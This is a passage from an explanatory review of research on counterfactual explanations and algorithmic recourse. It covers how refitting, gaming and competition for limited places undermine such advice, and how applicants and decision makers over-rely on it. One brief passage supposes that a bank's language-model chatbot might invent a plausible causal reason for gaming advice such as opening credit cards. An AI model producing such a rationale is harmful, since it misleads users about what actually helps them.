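König and colleagues prove that if the model does use effect variables, advice about causes stays valid under either of two extra assumptions. One is that the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh before the second application, like the weather and the examination questions. The other is that these influences stay the same, and that people's features reveal as much about the influences after the change as before. This last condition holds, for instance, if each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It fails for the software engineers because GitHub activity reveals a person's autonomy only if they have no degree.

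Neither proof covers the usual case, in which a loan applicant's unrecorded circumstances have changed in part. For example, the applicant may have the same spending habits but a different employer.

### How much acceptance falls in simulations

König and colleagues tested advice on six datasets, each with one cause variable and one effect variable. Five were artificial, and one was based on real students' first-year college grades. The researchers computed advice for people the model rejected, simulated what would happen if everyone followed it, and refitted the model to data in which a third of the records came from these people.

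In the college setting, the share of advice followers whom the model accepted fell by about 80 percentage points after the refit, for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. In four of the artificial settings, the share fell by 85 to 98 points. With improvement-focused recourse, it didn't fall in any of the six settings.

In the fifth artificial setting, acceptance fell by only 1 point for counterfactual explanations and 16 points for the individual version of causal recourse, so advice to game the rule doesn't always defeat itself. König and colleagues also made the effect variable easier to change so that these two methods would recommend changing it. The experiments show how badly such advice can fail, but not how often a real lender's letters would contain it.

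### Why accuracy can fall even when applicants improve

Most counterfactual advice moves people close to a model's decision boundary, where the model makes the most mistakes. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse can therefore make decisions less accurate, even if nobody games the rule.

Suppose a model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and rejects 100 people who each have a 10% chance. The table shows how many of these decisions will be mistakes, depending on what the 100 people do next.

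| What the 100 people do | Chance of repaying | Decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | Reject | 10 |
| Game their way to the boundary | 10% | Accept | 90 |
| Improve just enough to reach the boundary | 50% | Accept | 50 |
| Improve well beyond the boundary | 95% | Accept | 5 |

When people improve just enough to be approved, 40 more of them can repay, but the model makes five times as many mistakes. Its predictions about these people go from fairly certain to as uncertain as they can be.

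Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice raises the error rate whenever the model is the best possible predictor, the threshold is 50% and at least some rejected people follow advice that takes them to the decision boundary. In one of their examples, two equally large groups have features that follow overlapping bell curves. If everyone the model rejects follows the advice, the error rate rises from roughly 10% to 31% when they all truly improve, and to 50% when none of them do. For a less accurate model, gaming raises the error rate if more than half of the people who follow the advice would have defaulted.

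Fokkema and colleagues also simulated recourse on census data, where the model predicts who has a high income. They assumed that people who changed their features would be as likely to have a high income as others with those features, and estimated that likelihood with a separate model. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression and from 18% to 76% for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model. But it fell from 15% to 5% for a model that combines many decision trees. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions occur when a model does little better than guessing about the people it rejects.

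They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that the whole approach needs rethinking. That conclusion depends a good deal on judging recourse by the number of mistaken decisions. If a repaid loan earns the bank as much as a default costs it, the bank breaks even on average when it lends to people with a 50% chance of repaying, just as it does when it rejects them. But if it lends to 100 such people, about 50 get a loan they can repay. Accuracy may still matter because the other 50 or so default, and a default can leave a person worse off than a second rejection.

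As the last row of the table shows, the bank can avoid the problem by recommending changes that take people well past the boundary. This is a reason to require a high chance of success in improvement-focused recourse.

A decision maker that expects people to follow its advice can also tighten its rule in advance. Fokkema and colleagues analyse this when the available rules are flexible enough to cancel out the advice's effect. If applicants only game the rule, the best tightened rule is exactly as accurate as the best rule without recourse. It can match that accuracy by accepting the same people as before, some of whom must now make pointless changes to get in. If applicants truly improve, a bank can lend to the same people, but some of them must first become more likely to repay, so the bank can make fewer mistakes than without recourse.

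### Designing the rule and the advice together

A bank could also look for a rule that still works after people follow the advice based on it. Whether it can find one by refitting depends on how strongly people respond to that advice.

Suppose the refitted weight on cards is always 2 minus r times the weight now in use, where r measures how strongly people respond to the rule. If r = 0.5, a bank that starts with a weight of 2 will refit it to 1, then 1.5, then 1.25, and settle at about 1.33. If r = 1, the weight will alternate between 2 and 0 forever, like that of the bank that swings between s + 2c ≥ 10 and s ≥ 8. If r is greater than 1, the swings grow.

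Avasarala and colleagues study this problem for rules with many features. The decision maker scores people with a weighted sum and recommends the action a that maximises

score after a − cost(a)/κ.

A larger κ makes every change easier, so people change more. The effort required grows with the square of the change, and a causal graph determines how each action affects the other features and the true outcome. Under these assumptions, the best action is proportional to κ and is the same for everyone, since there is no threshold at which an applicant could stop.

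The optimal rule is hard to find directly, because a search that makes small improvements can get stuck. Avasarala and colleagues therefore look for a stable one. The decision maker publishes a rule, people follow the advice, the decision maker refits the rule to the results, and so on. They prove that with enough data this process gets as close as desired to a stable rule if

κ < γ/(βΛ).

The symbols γ and β have new meanings here. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the best ones, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes with the data and the weights. Λ measures how strongly an action affects the features and the outcome, given how hard the action is. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most κβΛ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth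 of its starting value. The stable rule is also close to the optimal one when κ and Λ are small.

They simulated the process on partly artificial loan data with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. On the loan data, repeated refitting settled quickly when κ was small but never did when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds for every κ they tried. The theorem guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, so a bank couldn't use it to predict whether its refitting will settle.

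Changing the weights slightly in each round, instead of refitting them completely, led to steadily smaller changes on both datasets. The card example shows why this can work. With r = 1, if the bank moves its weight only halfway to the refitted value, the weight goes from 2 to 1 and then stays there.

After people had responded, the stable rules made smaller errors than a rule fitted once to the original data. Their advantage grew with κ, and they were close to the best rules that a long random search found.

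König and colleagues point out that a stable rule also keeps its advice valid, since refitting does not change the rule. But a stable rule can still reward gaming. In the card example, each card still counts for one point once the rule is stable. In the experiments of Avasarala and colleagues, the recommended actions shifted towards whichever features were easiest to change, including features at the end of the causal chain. A bank that wants to avoid recommending changes to such features has to both stabilise its rule and restrict its advice.

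The effects of each action in these experiments came from regressions based on a causal graph that Avasarala and colleagues assumed was correct. They leave uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### Competition for limited places

Suppose a scholarship fund gives its 40 places to the highest-scoring of 100 applicants, and only the same 100 people apply the next year. Even if the fund replaced all 40 scholars, it could accept only 40 of the 60 people it had rejected, and each of them would take a current scholar's place.

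When the number of places is fixed, advice can fail even if the scoring model never changes and everyone truly improves. The score an applicant needs depends on who else applies and how much the others have improved. The proofs of performative validity assume a fixed threshold, so they don't apply.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates and two places. The cutoff is 0.51, and the two rejected candidates learn that this score would have been enough. Both raise their scores to 0.51 and apply again, together with two newcomers. One newcomer scores higher, so only one place is left for the two people who followed the advice.

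In the scholarship example, reaching the old cutoff is almost no use, because the 40 people already at or above it still fill all the places. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested this in simulations on income, credit and artificial data. Advising rejected people to reach the old cutoff got barely more of them accepted than giving no advice.

Jabbari's alternative is to predict how far the cutoff will rise and set a higher target. The method minimises

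average effort − λ × share of rejected people later accepted,

where λ says how much effort an acceptance is worth. The decision maker can give everyone the same target, or it can set personal targets and choose whom to advise.

Personal targets led to the highest acceptance rates, but they often required nearly as much effort as the method allowed. A common target often gave a better trade-off between acceptance and effort. In one test on Californian income data, with a generous limit on effort, personal targets got 51% of rejected people accepted at an average effort of 1.11, while a common target got about as many accepted at 0.61.

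Advising fewer people can prevent a lot of wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, Jabbari found that advising everyone who could reach their target, rather than only selected people, raised the average effort by half but the share accepted only from 13.9% to 14.4%. In a test on German credit data, when only half of the people followed their advice, acceptance was still two thirds as high as when everyone did, partly because those who followed it competed less with one another.

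The people who get no advice may mostly belong to one group. On another income dataset, Jabbari's method, which wasn't designed to treat groups equally, advised 84% of the rejected men who could reach the old cutoff and 67% of the rejected women who could. Acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points among rejected men and 11 among rejected women.

### When the competition never ends

Applicants may keep improving year after year. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models a university that admits a fixed share of applicants and bases its scoring rule on the average profile of those it admits. The admitted applicants therefore determine both the score the others need and the features they have to improve.

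In a simulation, rejected candidates could raise their score on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, but couldn't change their college grades. Their test scores rose quickly for about 20 rounds, then levelled off near the maximum of 340. Yang and Zhu compare this to what sociologists call involution, in which everyone works harder and the standard rises with them. In their model, the process can end with a rule that depends only on features nobody can change, which leaves the rejected candidates with no recourse. The model doesn't include a true outcome, so it can't show whether the extra preparation makes anyone a better student.

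Ceccon and colleagues simulated a population in which newcomers arrive, some rejected people give up, and others fail to make the recommended changes. When people were advised to reach the latest cutoff, only about 40% of those who fully followed the advice and applied again were accepted. Adding a fixed safety margin made the advice more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it.

They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to set a target score based on who was applying. At the same level of reliability, more people managed to follow this advice than advice with a fixed margin. Advice that had to stay valid for five rounds instead of one was harder to follow under every method. A real institution would also need training data, and if it trained the system on live applicants, the first ones would get poor advice.

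### Which remedies still work

Safety margins still help when places are limited, but less than they do against an ordinary model update, because the cutoff rises if everyone gets the same margin and follows the advice.

Promising to accept people who follow the advice works only if the decision maker limits the number of promises. The scholarship fund could reserve 10 of next year's 40 places and make 10 promises. This would protect the people who receive the promises but leave new applicants only 30 places to compete for.

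Advice that focuses on real improvement no longer makes acceptance likely once many people follow it, but rejected applicants still benefit from having followed it. Someone who saves eight months of expenses and is refused a loan still has the savings, while someone who opens two credit cards and is rejected has gained nothing.

If there are several decision makers, they could coordinate. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) considers many applicants and many lenders, each lender with a limited number of places. Suppose two banks have one place each. Ana needs 2 units of effort to qualify at the first bank and 3 at the second, while Ben needs 2 at the first and 10 at the second. If each is advised to take the easiest route, both will prepare for the first bank and one of them won't get a loan. A planner would send Ana to the second bank and Ben to the first, and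 both would get loans for a total of 5 units of effort.

Khotanlou and colleagues give each possible match a value that falls as the effort it requires rises, then use a standard matching algorithm to find the assignment with the highest total value. If there are at least as many places as applicants, moving places between lenders can give everyone their easiest option. If there are fewer, some applicants will go without, however the planner distributes the places.

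The method needs a central planner who knows how hard each change is for each applicant, and lenders that don't mind which applicants they get. Competing banks are unlikely to agree to this, but a public body that runs several training or housing schemes might.

A single institution can still be honest about the odds. The scholarship fund could publish the cutoffs from the last five years and the number of places for next year. It could also describe a score as "enough last year" instead of "enough".

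## What applicants take a counterfactual to promise

A scholarship fund that describes a score as "enough last year" leaves little doubt about what it is claiming. The bank's letter is easier to misread. An applicant who reads "If you had held three credit cards instead of one, we would have approved your loan" could take it in four ways:

- as a fact about the past, that the model the bank used that day would have accepted the same application with three cards on it
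- as a promise that the bank will approve the loan if the applicant comes back with three cards
- as a claim about causes, that holding more cards makes people better at repaying
- as advice that opening two cards is the best thing for this applicant to do

The calculation behind the letter supports only the claim about the past decision. The promise of future approval fails if the bank has refitted its model by the time the applicant reapplies, or if too many other people have followed the same letter. The claim about causes is false in this example. To give real advice, the bank would need to know about the applicant's life as well as its own model.

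### What the letter leaves out

A counterfactual's claim about the past decision holds only if everything else on the application stays the same. Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that people make when they treat a counterfactual as useful guidance. They assume (1) that changing a feature corresponds to a definite action, and (2) that the spread of the training data shows how hard one change is compared with another. They also assume (3) that the change doesn't affect other parts of the applicant's life, and (4) that the model is stable, that it has only two possible outcomes, and that further change in the same direction always helps the applicant.

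Suppose the bank's letter says only that the applicant needs a higher income to be approved, and gives the amount. An applicant who stays in the same job while waiting for a raise may need a smaller increase than the bank stated, because their length of employment also grows. If six more months in the job would be enough without a raise, they don't need to work especially hard to get one. The applicant can't learn this from a letter that mentions only income, nor can they learn that changing jobs could hurt their chances.

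The choice of features can also depend on how a lender scales its data. One lender's scaling might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while another's might make $10,000 equivalent to a year. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person, who might wrongly conclude that the lenders disagree about what makes a good borrower.

Doing more than the letter suggests isn't always safe either. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. Few people can control such factors precisely, and someone who overshoots may end up worse off than before.

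Approval can also come at different interest rates. An applicant who wants a cheap loan may make the change the letter suggests and qualify only for an expensive one, without learning that a different change would have led to a better rate. The bank decides which rate the explanation is about and could choose the one that earns it the most.

Applicants may also misunderstand what is to blame for a decision. Because counterfactuals name the easiest changes to make, they can conceal that the decision depended largely on something like race. Applicants may then believe they could have controlled the result when they mostly couldn't.

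According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that binds the bank even after a model update. Without such a law or a commitment from the bank, a statement that it "would have approved" an application doesn't bind it. Applicants might naturally take the statement as a promise anyway, since they mainly want to know what will happen next time. But in the experiments described below, researchers never changed the model before people acted or asked them whether they took the explanation as a promise, so the evidence on this misreading is weaker than on the others.

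### Buying an office plant to earn more

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people take counterfactuals as claims about causes. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual for each of nine features, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

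Some of the features, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise people's pay. Others, such as a penthouse flat, are more likely to result from high pay, and a few, like the plant, seem unrelated to it. For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people who had it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

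People who saw counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups did. The counterfactuals didn't significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary, compared with seeing the prediction alone. So participants' greater willingness to recommend buying a plant didn't simply come from a stronger belief that plant owners earn more.

The design rules out gaming as an explanation. A loan applicant might open two cards knowing that this will only change the score, but Tom gains nothing from a better prediction about his salary. So recommending the plant makes sense only if plants might raise his pay.

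The effect was small. The group people were in accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers (η² = 0.03). The effect didn't appear for the degree or for working in the public or private sector, which people already recommended strongly. Tešić and Hahn expect it to be at least as large in areas people know less about, which could include credit scoring, but they didn't test this.

They then repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a warning. For those who saw counterfactuals, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations didn't show what causes higher salaries. It lowered their recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

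The warning didn't remove all of the system's influence. In this larger experiment, just seeing the prediction made people recommend the changes more strongly. Tešić and Hahn found that people who received both counterfactuals and the warning still differed significantly from those who had never heard of the system.

If loan applicants make the same mistake, some will game the bank's rule without meaning to. They will open two credit cards because they believe this makes them better borrowers, and may then take on a loan they can't repay.

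### Following one plan when a better one exists

Upadhyay and colleagues tested what happens when people treat a counterfactual as advice but the algorithm lacks important information about the applicant. Participants played career counsellors for students rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course taken added one star. The counsellor could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable.

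The counsellors knew the students were short of money and might be evicted, so they had to get the students accepted as quickly as possible. Counsellors earned a bonus of 10 cents for a plan that succeeded in one semester, 5 cents for two semesters and 1 cent for three. They earned nothing for a plan that led to another rejection.

The hiring manager's feedback was either a counterfactual, which gave star ratings that would have been enough for the student to be accepted, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. In some tasks, the student could complete the courses implied by the counterfactual in two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have got the student accepted after two. The algorithm that produced the feedback had no information about the timetable or the risk of eviction.

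Two further experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of feature attributions and with a pair of counterfactuals. The table gives the result for each alternative first, then the result for reason codes. The effect size r is for the difference in semesters. An r of 0.1 is usually considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Alternative to reason codes | People analysed | Plans accepted | Semesters needed when the obvious plan was slow | Effect size |
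|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 0.61 |
| Feature attributions | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 0.27 |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 0.75 |

A single counterfactual didn't get significantly more students accepted than reason codes did, even though copying it guaranteed success. When the suggested courses were slow, about nine in ten of the successful plans based on a counterfactual took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. When the suggested courses were quick, counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08 (r = 0.38).

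Most participants followed the counterfactual closely. Those given reason codes more often mentioned time when explaining their choices, and many skipped the most important skill if its courses came too late. Upadhyay and colleagues interpret the result as overreliance on counterfactuals.

Some of this may have been caution, since the counterfactual was the only plan participants knew would work. But they could earn five times as much for a two-semester plan as for a three-semester one, so a faster plan was worth trying if it had more than a one-in-five chance of success. For a real student, another rejection might be much worse than a delay, so keeping to the safe plan could be sensible.

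Giving people two counterfactuals raised acceptance (r = 0.51). When one of the two suggestions was quick, it also led to faster plans than reason codes did, averaging 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34 (r = 0.44). When both were slow, people mostly chose one of them anyway, and some felt they had no alternative. The speed averages leave out failed plans, so they don't count students whose counsellors tried a faster plan that didn't work.

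Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, and 74% to 76% preferred the alternative. They said counterfactuals were more specific and made it easier to choose courses. So a lender that asked its customers which kind of letter they preferred could end up choosing the one that serves them worse.

Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately made the timetables slow, and nobody knows how often real advice conflicts this badly with an applicant's circumstances. They argue that such conflicts are probably common, because no algorithm can account for everything that matters in a person's life. Their participants were also choosing for invented students. Someone whose own home was at risk might think harder about the timetable, or might be less willing to give up the only plan that was sure to work.

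### Living up, or down, to a prediction

A rejection letter also reveals how the bank expects the applicant to behave. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied how people behave after learning what was predicted about them. Their 566 participants played borrowers in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them all to the borrower, which tripled them to 30. The borrower could then return any amount, including nothing.

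Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Other borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their survey answers to predict whether they would return more than 10, and that the investor had seen the prediction before investing. They chose an amount for each possible prediction before finding out which one they had received, so Bauer and Gill could see how each person responded to both.

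Borrowers with a favourable prediction returned 13.45 units, 11% more than those without a prediction. Borrowers with an unfavourable prediction that the investor had ignored returned 9.13, or 25% less than those without a prediction. The change came mainly from people whom the prediction didn't fit. Borrowers who had described themselves as inclined to return favours cut their repayment by 31% if the model predicted that they would be selfish. The less generous ones raised theirs by 32% if it predicted the opposite.

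Bauer and Gill asked borrowers what they thought the investor expected, but didn't measure whether borrowers saw themselves differently. Borrowers thought the investor expected 12.56 units when there was no prediction and 5.79 after an unfavourable one. Part of the effect remained when the investor hadn't seen the prediction, which suggests that borrowers used the prediction as a starting point for deciding what was normal. Borrowers returned even less when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, perhaps because they took this as a sign that the investor didn't expect much. This extra drop didn't occur when the prediction came from human experts.

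The game had no contract and no penalty for keeping the money, so the effect on real loans is likely to be smaller. Bauer and Gill also disclosed predictions rather than counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that three cards would have been enough might infer that the bank trusts people with three cards to repay, and feel more obliged to repay after opening that many. Or they might mainly remember that the bank once expected them to default. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, but it gives banks reason to be careful about how they describe an applicant's prospects.

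Disclosure can also make a model look better than it is. When borrowers knew that the investor had seen the prediction, the prediction was 19% more accurate than without disclosure, because people's behaviour had shifted towards what was predicted.

### Chatbots that add a reason

A chatbot can turn a bare counterfactual into detailed, personal guidance. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built one around a model that predicts heart disease risk. A standard program generated counterfactuals using only factors a patient can change, such as body weight, and GPT-4-Turbo turned them into recommendations with steps to follow. Users could ask questions or reject a suggestion as impractical, and charts let them check how a change would affect the predicted risk.

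Thirty-four people with some knowledge of heart disease tried the system in the role of a patient. Fourteen had little or no experience with chatbots, and 20 had used them before but had no technical knowledge of AI. They had to find the main reason for a patient's predicted risk, find ways to lower it and work out the effect of a particular change. Between 82% and 94% completed each task, but those who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher overall than the others (p = 0.006).

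Only 29% of the novices used the charts to verify the recommendations, compared with 65% of the experienced users. The novices seldom asked detailed follow-up questions, and some just thanked the chatbot and said they would follow its suggestions. Both groups trusted the chatbot about equally.

Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of overreliance here but acknowledge that they didn't measure it. That would have required including some bad recommendations and counting how many people accepted them. They noticed no invented or harmful answers in the conversations, so the novices' trust did them no harm in this study. The main study also had no group that received counterfactuals without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot made people more trusting.

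The chatbot's design could encourage people to read counterfactuals as claims about causes. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend prompting the language model to give causal reasons for each suggestion, although the prediction model learned only correlations. For exercise or smoking, the language model can draw on established medical knowledge. But a bank's chatbot asked to justify opening two cards might produce a plausible reason why having more cards makes people better borrowers, and a novice would be unlikely to question it.

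They also recommend filtering out suggestions that make no medical sense, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. This makes the advice safer, but it hides a sign that the model's correlations are a poor guide to action. If the filter changes a suggestion instead of discarding it, someone has to run the new version through the model before claiming it would lower the predicted risk.

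### Which remedies have been tested?

The warning about correlation worked in Tešić and Hahn's experiment, but it might do less for a loan applicant. Tom's adviser has no reason to recommend buying a plant once they understand that plants don't raise salaries, but an applicant who understands that cards don't help people repay still has a reason to open two, because the bank will approve the loan. The warning could lead people who would have gamed the rule by mistake to do so knowingly, though they would be less likely to believe that the cards had made the loan affordable.

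Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend telling users about the known faults of language models and advising them to consult an expert if a suggestion seems impractical. They didn't test either warning. The second also depends on people noticing that something is wrong, which the novices made little effort to do.

Offering several options has better support, although it made students faster only when one of the options suited them. A bank could therefore offer options that require different things, such as time, money or a change of job, instead of two versions of the same plan. Upadhyay and colleagues also consider interactive tools promising. In studies of one such tool, GAM Coach, people preferred plans they had adjusted to their own needs. But those studies mainly measured opinions, which were a poor guide in the internship experiments. A letter could also combine a counterfactual with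 reason codes, but participants in the internship experiments saw only one kind of explanation in each task.

None of these studies tested expiry dates or statements of uncertainty. Either would make the bank's letter more honest but could also push applicants towards gaming. For example, if the bank guarantees its advice for one year and an applicant needs two years to save four more months of expenses, they can only make the change to their cards in time.

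Uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose an applicant values the loan at 15 units of effort. Saving for four months takes 12 units, so the loan alone justifies it only if the chance of approval is at least 80%. Opening two cards takes 2 units, so a chance of about 13% is enough. An applicant who learns that the advice has a 70% chance of still working will therefore stop saving but go on opening cards, unless the savings are worth having for their own sake. A bank that tells applicants this chance should also tell them what they keep if the second application fails.

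### Who is at fault when the advice is bad?

Overreliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong or doesn't support the action, so an applicant who opens two cards to become a better borrower is relying on the letter too much. But the term suggests that the applicant should have known better, and often they had no way to. A loan officer who uses AI advice can at least check it against the applicant's file. The applicant can't inspect the model, doesn't know when the bank will replace it, and has no data on whether cards help people repay.

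A bank could reply that it gave an explanation and never claimed to give advice. If it were held responsible for everything applicants did afterwards, it would have good reason to go back to vague reason codes. It also can't know that an applicant has a sick parent or is about to move. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because to respect people's autonomy by giving them suitable advice, a lender would first have to collect private information about their health, families and plans.

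They compare the lender with a lawyer. People tell lawyers private things and let them make important decisions, yet few would say that hiring one makes a client less free. But a lawyer, unlike a lender giving a counterfactual, has a duty to act in the client's interests. By collecting more information, a lender could give better advice, but it could also more easily choose advice that suits itself.

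It seems fairest to divide responsibility by who could have known about the problem. The bank should answer for what it knows about its model, including how long the advice is likely to stay valid and whether the recommended change has any known effect on repayment. Applicants are better placed to judge whether a change suits their lives, provided the bank makes clear that the change is one way to qualify and there may be others.

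On the applicant's side, the counsellors in the internship experiments come closest to overreliance, since they had the timetable in front of them and knew about the risk of eviction. But they couldn't check whether a faster plan would work. The adviser is more clearly responsible for the causal misreading. In Tešić and Hahn's experiment, a short warning removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals, and a bank that knows cards don't help people repay could include such a warning in every letter at almost no expense.

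## Reliance by people who decide with AI advice

Suppose a loan officer makes the bank's final decision. The officer sees the applicant's file, the model's recommendation to reject, and the counterfactual that the recommendation would have changed if the applicant had three credit cards instead of one. Unlike the applicant, the officer can overrule the model. A doctor who uses diagnostic software is in a similar position.

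Like the applicant's letter, the counterfactual the officer sees describes only the model, which may be wrong about whether this applicant would repay. Experiments are needed to find out whether seeing it improves the officer's decisions, but many experiments on the subject can't show this.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) defines trust as a user's belief that the AI will help them achieve their goals in uncertain situations where they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour. An officer relies on a model by doing what it recommends, and may do so despite distrusting it, for example to avoid an argument with a manager.

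In experiments on AI advice, overreliance means only following advice that is wrong. Its opposite, underreliance, means rejecting advice that is right.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Someone relies on advice appropriately if they can tell when it is right or wrong and act on the difference. A rise in reliance doesn't show whether this ability has improved or worsened. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 80 of 100 applications. The next table compares an officer's decisions without explanations and with each of two hypothetical kinds of explanation.

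| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70 |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |
| Explanation B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |

Both explanations raise reliance by the same amount, but the officer makes far fewer mistakes with A and slightly more with B. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because an officer who blindly followed every recommendation would get 80 decisions right, ten more than the officer who got no explanations.

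An experiment can detect overreliance only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers count those cases separately. If they report only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, they have measured reliance but not whether it was excessive.

Researchers can measure reliance better if people make a decision before they see the advice. An officer who was already going to reject a good applicant hasn't been misled by a mistaken recommendation to reject. With the first decision on record, researchers can count how often people who started out right kept their decision when the AI was wrong, and how often people who started out wrong changed theirs when the AI was right. To find out what the explanation adds, they also need a group that gets the advice without an explanation.

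Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty of them recorded a first decision. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. This matters because an explanation that made people reject all the AI's advice would look excellent in a study that measured only overreliance. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks they had no reason to be good at.

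### Persuasion or checking?

An officer may take an explanation, especially a precise one, as a sign that the model is competent. If so, explanations should make people follow its advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong.

Or an explanation might help people check the advice. A loan officer might read that an applicant with a secure job and a short history in the country was rejected, but would have been approved with two more credit cards. If the officer knows that having more cards doesn't help anyone repay, they have reason to look at the application again. If explanations work this way, people should follow wrong advice less often and right advice about as often as before.

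In *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) describes experiments that show persuasion quite clearly. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option when the choice is put this way. An AI system then recommended whichever option the participant had not chosen.

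Only about a fifth to a quarter of participants who had made the typical choice switched to the AI's option. Between a third and nearly a half switched when the system added a counterfactual explanation, that in previous cases the outcome would have been worse under the participant's option. A matching causal explanation, that earlier outcomes were good because of the recommended programme, had no such effect.

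Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the AI's advice was neither right nor wrong, and switching to it wasn't overreliance. Byrne suggests that counterfactuals lead people to think through possibilities they had skipped. This counterfactual was also about what would have happened to people, whereas the loan officer's is about what a model would have recommended, so the officer has less reason to be influenced by it.

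Explanations also seem to persuade clinicians. In a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 physicians and pharmacists saw AI recommendations about chemotherapy. According to King's College London, the study compared counterfactuals with three other types of explanation and no explanation, and included both correct and incorrect recommendations. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) report in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* that the clinicians accepted recommendations more readily when they came with an explanation, but that the explanations didn't help them spot the incorrect ones. The clinicians found counterfactuals and examples easiest to understand, so understanding an explanation better apparently wasn't enough to catch the errors.

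Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of clinicians, and five found that explanations increased trust in the AI. That increase is an improvement only if the clinicians had trusted the AI too little before.

### An app that is always wrong

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactual with causal explanations in four experiments with 720 people. Half of the groups learned about an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally, and the others about an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. The apps used the same numbers and logic under different names, so they differed only in how familiar the subject was.

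Each participant first saw 16 of the app's decisions with explanations. A counterfactual explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units of alcohol, and the matching causal explanation was that she was under the limit because she drank few units. Participants then got 16 new cases without the app's decisions. Depending on the experiment, they either predicted what the app would decide or imagined that the case was their own and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations.

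| Experiment | App's decisions | Task | Answers that matched the app: alcohol | Answers that matched the app: chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Predict the app | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | Right | Decide for oneself | 63% | 57% |
| 3a | Wrong | Predict the app | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | Wrong | Decide for oneself | 43% | 53% |

People who had watched the alcohol app get everything wrong matched its answers less often than the 50% expected from guessing, because they relied on what they knew about drinking even when asked to predict the app. They had no such knowledge about the chemicals, and their answers were close to chance.

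In both experiments with the app that gave wrong answers, counterfactuals didn't expose its errors better than causal explanations did, and they didn't make people absorb more of them. Knowing the subject did protect people. An experienced loan officer may be protected like the drinkers, while a new one may be vulnerable like the chemical handlers.

These experiments don't directly test overreliance. Participants didn't see the app's advice on the cases they had to decide, so they couldn't follow or overrule it. Every group received explanations, so we can't tell whether the two types helped or harmed compared with no explanation. An app that is always wrong is also easier to catch than one that is wrong one time in ten.

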